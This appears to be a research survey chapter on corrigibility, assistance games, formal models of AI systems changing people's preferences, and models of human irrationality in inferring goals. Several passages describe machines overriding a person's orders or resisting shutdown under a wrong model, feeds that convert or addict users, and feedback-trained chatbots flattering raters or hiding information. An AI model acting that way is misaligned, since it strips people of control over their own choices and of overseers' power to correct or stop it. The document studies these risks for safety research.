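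A model may also leave out the fact that people adapt to the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a machine are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the machine assigns that only a 30% chance.

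She puts her block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do this, and someone building the tall one would do it half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the machine puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, the machine puts its block at the side, and they get the tall shape anyway. Whenever the machine initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, she cannot correct it with any move, even if she is perfectly rational.

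Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a machine that treats her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the tall shape could make that clear by starting on top, so the machine takes a block at the side to mean the wide one. They prove that this works when each goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside for the person, and the person is close to fully rational. But someone who wanted the tall shape and started at the side without meaning anything by it would get the wide one.

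### Preferences that don't rank everything

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a machine that learns a person's preferences, such as how much butter a cook wants in a risotto, from comparisons. If the cook sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will defer to her only if it is uncertain what she wants, as in the original off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 noisy comparisons. Machines that kept only a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred.

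The longer paper then drops the assumption that people can rank any two options. Suppose Alice judges meals by health and by pleasure, and has no fixed way of trading one against the other. If an app makes her choose between soup and a burger, she may weigh health slightly more one day and pleasure slightly more the next, and so reverse her choice. A machine that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate of that ranking, it will stop deferring to her. Chatbot developers create the same problem when they require raters to pick the better of two replies.

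Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare two options, and have the machine learn a separate value for each thing they care about. They prove that, under this approach, no alternative is clearly better than deferring to the person if she is rational. This would stop a machine from "correcting" Alice when neither meal is better for her overall. But it gives the machine no way to help her choose between them, and a machine that is certain of her preferences would still override her genuine mistakes.

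### Erring towards obedience

A machine that acts on inferred preferences can justify overriding anyone, because its model can classify the order, and any protest, as a mistake. Carey gives an example in which this is harmful. A machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which value it has. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine takes the risky option whatever she says, even if she tells it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in all the others.

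If programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, she can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys. That is worth 0.9 to her on average. Even this fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where she can shut it down. Carey's main point is that the proofs about deference assume the machine has the right model, but people most need an off switch when the model is wrong. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, checked separately, that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors.

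Others would give shutdown orders strict priority, so that no amount of other value can outweigh them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach to deference, and Benavoli and colleagues explain why a large bonus for complying isn't enough. If shutting down on command earns 100 points and each task earns 1, a machine with 101 tasks left still has a reason to resist. Strict priority suits shutdown because the order is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, but it works less well for vaguer rules. A machine that gave strict priority to never killing anyone might refuse to drive, since every trip risks a fatal accident.

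For ordinary orders, Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models are poor. This seems right for an assistant like Alice's. An unwise dinner does limited harm, and she can see what she ordered and learn from it. The drawback is that the assistant leaves many of her mistakes uncorrected.

The machine also has to determine which order to obey. While planning calmly, Alice told her assistant to refuse her fast food. Now it is Friday, she is tired, and she is ordering some. Suppose the assistant starts by treating each order as equally likely to reflect what she really wants, and assumes that she makes mistakes 5% of the time when calm and 20% of the time when tired. Then there is about an 83% chance that she wants it to refuse. If it assumes a 20% error rate for both, the chance is 50%. The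 obedient machine in Milli and colleagues' model follows the current order, so it would bring her the food.

### How quickly can an assistant learn?

How long a machine should err towards obedience depends partly on how fast its model can improve. Finding the best strategy in an assistance game usually takes far too much computation. However, researchers have built an approximate assistant for the game Minecraft that, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), handles more than 10^400 possible goals.

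*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for assistance games played over many rounds. In each round, the person acts on a preference, which can change from round to round. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward, which the assistant can also see.

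The two players are guaranteed at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best pair of fixed strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus a loss that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring factors for the size of the game, the loss over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking with more rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the loss grows only as T^(1/2), which is about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

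Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a share larger than 63%, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Suppose an app has three buttons, each of which orders a dinner, and its user has 20 different moods. The three dinners must be chosen so that together they suit as many moods as possible. With many buttons and moods, problems of this kind are hard to solve even approximately. The limit applies to the worst case, so many real tasks may be easier.

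These guarantees don't help much with mistaken orders. They require the person to follow a prescribed learning method too, and they assume the reward the assistant sees is correct. If Alice rates every burger highly in the evening and regrets eating it the next morning, the assistant could meet the guarantee as measured by her evening ratings and still serve her badly.

The guarantees also require that preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game in which the assistant has to name the person's preference. There are three possible preferences, but the person has only two signals. If the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance, one of the three comes up at most a third of the time, so a code that ignores it succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. But an opponent who chooses each preference based on the earlier rounds can always pick one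 that the pair will get right at most half the time. Switching codes at random doesn't help, because the pair has no private way to coordinate the switches. Their success rate therefore stays at least 1/6 below that of the best code in hindsight, however long they play.

Alice's case may not be this bad, because her tastes aren't chosen to defeat her assistant. But if a month of the assistant's suggestions has changed what she likes to eat, her preferences depend on earlier rounds, and the guarantee no longer applies.

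## Preferences the machine can change: formal models of manipulation and lock-in

Assistance games and methods for inferring preferences usually assume that the machine can learn what a person wants but can't change it. That is a poor assumption for a system someone uses every day. Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that people partly work out what they want by choosing and acting. For example, after choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak.

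A system that affects what people choose can score well on satisfaction either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. A model that assumes fixed preferences can't distinguish the two, because the person ends up satisfied either way.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining the system on fresh data doesn't help, because a system that millions of people use changes what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, while the new data still relies on the old concepts. That seems too strong, since people who live with such systems also develop new concepts and can use them in later feedback. A more serious problem is that the system may already have changed the people who give the feedback.

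### Adding the person to the model

Carroll and colleagues extend a standard tool from reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, which describes how actions move the world from one state to another and scores each step with a single reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) allows the reward function to change as well. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
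- Θ, the possible states of the person, each written θ.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and personal state θ′ if the world is now in state s and the person in state θ.
- R(s, a, s′; θ), how good that step is according to the person in state θ.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. θ includes anything that affects how she judges what the system does, such as her beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues doubt that being hungry should count as having different preferences, but current methods for learning reward functions tend to mix the two. Tired Alice and rested Alice would probably have different values of θ.

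A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In other words, no single policy π maximizes

E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)]

for every θ she could reach, where the sum runs over all the steps and E is the average over what might happen if the system follows π.

Even if we treat θ as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function that depends on it, someone still has to decide whether to score the burger that tired Alice eats by her tired or her rested preferences. One reasonable-sounding answer is to score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, but this has some strange results.

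### Converting Bob

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob a conspiracy theory, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores seeing a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10, while converted Bob scores them at +100 and −100. Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even in a future where he would believe it, and converted Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

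Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, or satisfaction as it occurs:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

where θₜ is Bob's state at step t. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 and each later one earns 100.

| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

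Adding up the scores makes sense only if 100 points mean the same to natural Bob and converted Bob, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. One could argue that if natural Bob really hates the idea, he should score it far below −100, and lower still the further ahead the system plans. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

Maximizing real-time reward can even favour influence that the person never wants. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but scores everything 20 points higher once they have been influenced. They prefer to be left alone whether or not they have been influenced. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. It is hard to describe this result as serving the person's preferences, though someone who thinks only feeling good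 matters might accept it.

### Holding people to their first preferences

A system could instead maximize *initial reward*, which scores every step by the person's state at the start, θ₀. It then can't raise its score by making Bob easier to please. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone.

But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the system would convert him again, regardless of what he now wanted. This is lock-in, the formal version of entrenchment. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily end the lock-in, because as long as the system keeps him converted, he will keep saying he likes what he sees.

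Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead him to reject them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores each further step at −10. A system that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one. Another hundred steps would total −1,000 by his new preferences, and other examples could make the loss arbitrarily large.

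Derek did want to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so someone who takes ambitions seriously might say the assistant was right to get him started. That ambition is a much less convincing reason to keep him writing after he has wanted to stop for years.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

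| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Ignores earlier objections, so it converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, or makes the person miserable by pursuing them |
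| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Can't aim at better preferences than the person would have developed alone, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Leaves the system doing nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still keeps a converted Bob converted |
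| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of the person, possibly an ideal one | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable (ParetoUD) | Those of every version the person could become | Often allows the system to do nothing else but stay inactive |

Several existing methods each resemble one of these objectives. A feed that uses reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement comes close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state when she clicked. Most feeds in use optimize only one step ahead, which is closer to myopic reward. Learning a user's initial preferences and then training a chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations resembles initial reward. Coherent extrapolated volition uses a privileged reward, as do methods that correct for biases,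 such as the one Evans and colleagues tested on walks past a doughnut shop.

Training chatbots on human feedback resembles optimizing final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it. The chatbot can then gain by flattering raters or hiding information from them as they read. If each whole reply counts as a step, the training is closer to optimizing myopic reward.

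These comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can tell what state the person is in. They identify influence that training could reward but don't measure how much of it happens. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 experiment, found that existing chatbots weren't sycophantic enough to polarize people's choices, which gives some reason for caution.

### Giving every version a veto

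Carroll and colleagues propose two of the objectives in the table themselves, including ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

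For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would favour their own career, but every version of Taylor prefers either career to staying undecided, so the system may encourage either one. Bob's natural self vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone.

This rule develops an idea from the debate over nudging. In 2019, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge may legitimately change someone's preferences if she judges afterwards that she is better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a nudge might manipulate her into approving of it, and proposed that she should approve both before and after. ParetoUD applies a similar test to a whole series of actions.

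Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD can recommend acting, because doing nothing loses when every version of the person agrees that another option is better. But that much agreement may be rare, and it gets harder to reach as systems become more persuasive. An assistant that could turn Alice into almost anyone, including someone who hates vegetables, would need approval from nearly all of those possible versions of her.

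### Why changing the planning horizon isn't enough

Converting Bob yields a net gain only from the third step, so a designer could stop the system from planning that far ahead. This does prevent some kinds of influence. A system that plans two steps ahead can't carry out a manipulation that takes five, and it has no reason to accept a smaller reward now for a larger one much later.

Carroll and colleagues prove that long planning horizons can make influence on a person's preferences inevitable. Their theorem covers simple cases in which each action has only one possible result, the person has two possible reward functions, and only the system can move her from the first to the second, and the change is permanent. If her long-run average satisfaction could be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once it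 plans far enough ahead.

Short horizons encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a feed optimized only for the next step will use it, while one optimized over a longer horizon may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a feed optimized over a longer horizon could also learn to addict its users.

The same kind of influence can become worthwhile and then stop being so as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving someone alone gains 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the gains turn into losses.

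| Steps planned | Leave them alone | Influence them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A system will influence the person only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. If this were the only kind of influence, a designer could choose a planning horizon outside that range. But a real feed can influence people in many ways, each with its own range, so there may be no horizon that avoids them all.

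It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's system chose recommendations by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. It picked only one video at a time, but its prediction covered the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave as if it planned for the whole session.

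### Estimating how a feed will change people

Ideally, developers would know how a feed will change its users before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what earlier feeds showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates a user's current tastes and how they will change after the next set of recommendations. Running it forward many times simulates how a new feed would change those tastes.

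Developers also need a way to judge changes in users' preferences. The 2022 paper scores what users choose by the preferences they have at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the feed had recommended items at random. Random recommendations are a rough substitute for life without the feed, since people without one would still ask friends and read newspapers.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a feed could get more engagement by moving everyone towards those tastes. The table gives average total scores when the researchers used the simulated users' true preferences.

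| Feed | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans further ahead and maximizes all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning further ahead increased engagement, but what users ended up choosing scored slightly below zero by their initial preferences. Training the feed on all three scores raised that figure to 6.21. Engagement was about 30% lower than for the feed that planned ahead and maximized engagement alone. This drop is more informative than the 6.21, because a feed is expected to do well on the scores it maximizes.

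Real developers can't see people's true preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. In the simulations, the model ranked the feeds it compared in the right order but overrated the worst one, estimating its score by people's initial preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their results show that the method can detect harmful changes under those conditions, but not how often real feeds cause them.

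### Which changes are legitimate?

A penalty for changing people's preferences also discourages changes they would be glad of. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, but she would score the nudge at −100. Once she is energized, she scores nudges at +100 and wants them even when she is tired again.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only those numbers has to treat the two cases the same, so any reason to treat them differently must come from something outside the model.

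*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. By that standard, converting Bob would cause an illegitimate change, and holding him to his old beliefs could prevent a legitimate one.

Some alignment researchers judge whether a change in a person's values is legitimate by how it comes about, whatever the new values are. They ask how far the person directed the change and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. If Alice takes a cooking class because she suspects she is missing something about lentils, she can quit at any time. She has no such control if her assistant secretly hides every other dish until she gives in, because she doesn't know it is happening. A feed that gradually fills with lentil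 recipes falls somewhere in between.

Under this test, it matters whether Diana signed up for the nudges and can turn them off. But being able to reverse a choice can't be the whole test, because Alice asked her assistant to refuse her fast food so that she couldn't change her mind on a Friday night.

A person's answers can change even when her values haven't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how to train AI on moral judgements that vary over time. If someone is gradually working out what she thinks, her later answers may deserve more weight. If she is just answering inconsistently, the system should use a method that is robust to noise. Choosing between these methods requires knowing why her answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

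### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on how a system may change people while it tries to improve their lives:

- *Inner coherence*: it should keep conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values within a set limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would otherwise have been.
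- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not worsen factual errors that shape what she wants.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Epistemic integrity would rule out that case if the conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs. Neither constraint would necessarily rule out a feed that slowly reduces someone's patience for anything longer than a short video, since she might have no false beliefs and no regrets. Bounded influence is meant for cases like this.

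Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline. They limit both the distance at any moment and the total over time. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest that developers could instead compare what the person would choose in one fixed situation, with the system and under the baseline.

Suppose Alice would pick the salad from a test menu 30% of the time without her assistant and 40% of the time with it. If that 10-point difference lasts twelve months, the monthly differences add up to 120 points, the same total as a 60-point difference that lasts two months. A limit on the total therefore heavily restricts lasting changes, including ones Alice is glad of.

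The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of no teaching. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and leave the choice of baseline open. Helping Alice lose her taste for burgers counts as influence if the baseline is having no assistant, but if the baseline is a good dietitian, an assistant that leaves her tastes alone could exceed the limit.

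## Tests of realistic and rational models of human behaviour

An assistant needs a model of how Alice chooses, whether it is tracking its own influence on her or ordering her dinner. The proofs about inference show how much damage a wrong model can do in the worst case, but not how much it does in ordinary cases. Researchers test this by giving a system different models of a person and comparing the results.

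Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people. They couldn't assign biases to real ones, and they would have had no independent record of what real people wanted. A rational planner adds the immediate reward of each action to the value of what is likely to follow, then picks the action with the highest total. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality:

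- random noise, as in noisy rationality
- misjudging how predictable the results of one's actions are
- optimism or pessimism about which outcomes will happen
- a distorted sense of gains and losses, including loss aversion
- judging an experience by its best moment instead of its total
- three forms of short-sightedness: steep discounting, hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead

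A system then watched these people act and estimated their goals. When it treated a biased person as noisily rational, its estimate could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A system that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that she must value the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. An assistant could make the same mistake about Alice if she always eats next door to her office because she never considers places further away.

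A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, the system did much better with a model that had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength than with one that assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when its model mixed up steep discounting and a short planning horizon. But someone still had to specify that the person was short-sighted.

### Mistakes that reveal goals

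Chan and colleagues found that a system with the correct model of a biased person could learn more from that person than from a rational one. This was true at some level of every kind of irrationality except the distorted sense of gains and losses. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative.

This happens because behaviour reveals a goal only if people with different goals behave differently. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. Out of four possible sets of goals, the system typically gave the right one a probability of about 50% after watching the three-step planners, but only 25%, no better than guessing, after watching the seven-step planners.

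Random mistakes can help in the same way. Suppose a doughnut is worth either 1 or 3 more to Alice than a salad. If she is perfectly rational, she takes the doughnut every time in both cases. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often she takes it shows how strong her preference is.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That seems premature. A robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias, so the finding is a better argument for studying people's mistakes than for encouraging them.

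### Learning the bias from data

A system that assumes the wrong explanation for someone's mistakes can do as much harm as one that assumes no explanation. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributes her lateness to impatience might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

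Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned goals into moves on a grid, then used it to work out unknown goals. Behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases, so they had to make further assumptions. In one version, they assumed the person's goals were known in 7,000 of 8,000 examples. In the other, they knew none of the goals but started by assuming that people are nearly rational.

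They scored each version by the share of the maximum reward a perfect planner could earn using the inferred goals. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people, the version with known goals scored about 90%, and the version that assumed people were nearly rational scored 86%. The same kind of network scored 80% when trained to assume noisy rationality and 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality. Without either known goals or the assumption of near-rationality, the score fell below 3%.

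The network could only approximate planning, which lowered its score. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner scored 98% and the network with known goals 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but their detailed results are more mixed. For a person who discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee it, an exact planner that wrongly assumed rationality scored 96% and the network 91%. When the same person also made random mistakes, the exact planner scored 48% and the network over 98%.

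The scoring also reflects a choice about which preferences to serve. It gives credit for what people would get if they planned perfectly, so a system that helped someone reach the tempting reward she was heading for could score badly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether better models reliably lead to better inferences. They prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error about the person's goals, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the system observed. Under a further assumption, they prove a more hopeful result:

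average squared error about goals ≤ (2/*c*) × average error of the model

The model's error here is the gap between real and predicted behaviour in the situations the person meets, and *c* measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes between goals. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The assumption roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her never makes her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many common biases seem to satisfy the assumption, but they also described a simple navigation task in which it fails.

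The researchers tested the result with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built a model that imitated the players, then blended it in different proportions with a near-perfect pilot. The closer the blend was to the real players, the better the system inferred where they were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and Alice's goals are harder to infer.

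### Cooking with a partner

To help someone, an assistant has to act alongside them as well as infer their goal. Another player's unexpected mistake does a system no harm in a competitive game, but it can ruin the plan in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a system makes a move that would earn both players 8 if the person replied perfectly, but the person does not, and they get 1, the worst possible result.

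The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. They trained some AI partners with copies of themselves or with other AI players, which in effect prepared them for people who play like skilled machines. They trained another with a model that imitated people and was built from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

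Sixty people then each played in five kitchens with one kind of AI partner. Teams whose partner had trained with the imitation model scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In one kitchen, the partner that had trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In another, it moved as if everyone would walk around the kitchen in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

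The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the awkward partners, which their simulated person couldn't do. If so, a team's score can make a bad model of people look better than it is, because the person adjusts to the AI system. A poor descriptive model can also do harm. In simulation, a planning system that relied on a slightly inaccurate model of its partner's behaviour got stuck in loops.

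A player may also want something that the game doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes someone who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes, although onion soup is the best strategy. An AI partner trained with a range of skilled players added onions anyway, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. The paper proposes training with simulated partners who have many different preferences, and calls these preferences biased. But someone who likes tomatoes isn't making a mistake, and a partner that "corrected" her would be putting the game's score ahead of what she wants.

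### Eight models of a builder

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled assistance games up to the building game Minecraft. A person starts building a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to work out what to build from what the person does. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, far fewer than the possible houses here.

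AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn to predict and act at the same time, never built more than about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the simulated person's work from 200 actions to 158.

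That test used a single simulated person. To find out which kind works best, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight:

- Two were rational models that learned to build houses as efficiently as possible. One approximates noisy rationality, and the other plans ahead.
- Three imitated recordings of five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with an expert helper in the other half. One model used the solo sessions, one used the sessions with a helper, and one used both.
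- Three combined one of these imitation models with planning.

The table shows both rational models and the versions of the other models that used all the recordings. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what real people did when building alone.

| Model of the builder | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
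| Rational, with planning | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model typically assigned a person's next action a probability of about 15%, and the noisily rational model about 1 in 200,000. But the imitation model built far too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning brought its pace much closer to that of people, but made its predictions slightly worse.

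Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the two rational models did worst, and those trained with imitation and planning generally did best.

Sixteen real people tried the assistant trained with the last model in the table. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the new assistant at 3.1, the human expert at 4.0 and the imitation assistant at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

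This is good evidence that an assistant trained with a realistic model can help real people, but weaker evidence against rational models, because no real person tried an assistant trained with one. The comparison with the imitation assistant is also a little unfair, because that assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help.

### How well do language models predict people?

Most chat assistants have no separate model of the user, so their assumptions about people come from general training. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of human participants in experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models reproduced the main effects, but their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's.

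The models were more rational than people in some situations and less rational in others. In one forecasting task, the best response to a new sales figure was to ignore it in a stable market and to move the forecast 94% of the way towards it in an unstable one. People moved their forecasts 59% of the way in the stable market and 89% in the unstable one. The models reacted less than people in both, so they were closer to the ideal in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one.

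Other studies look at what language models choose for themselves. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximize expected gains unless told to do otherwise. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices looked human, but for a different reason, which was the models' strong tendency to follow the most recent results. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), cites evidence that models discount the future more steeply than people do and are easier to nudge.

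None of this directly shows how well a model would predict what Alice will do. A language model might predict choices it would not make itself, just as a dietitian who eats sensibly can know that a client will order a burger. The risk is greatest when developers use a model's own choices as a substitute for people's, for example to train an assistant on simulated users. For narrow tasks, a much simpler model may work. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a model with four parameters predicted people's choices between gambles fairly well, with a correlation above 0.75.

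### Guessing at motives

Some newer systems try to infer why people do things. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework even though she wants to learn the subject. A system that only predicts her behaviour will offer to do the next assignment too.

The system takes screenshots of someone's computer over several days and has a language model describe what the person does. The model then groups these observations, looking for patterns and tensions, and proposes a motive for each group. It repeats the process across days to find recurring motives.

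Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. The inferred motives scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the participants were, while statements from an existing system that mostly reports facts scored −0.37. The motives scored slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference could be due to chance.

In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for meeting underlying needs, while actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

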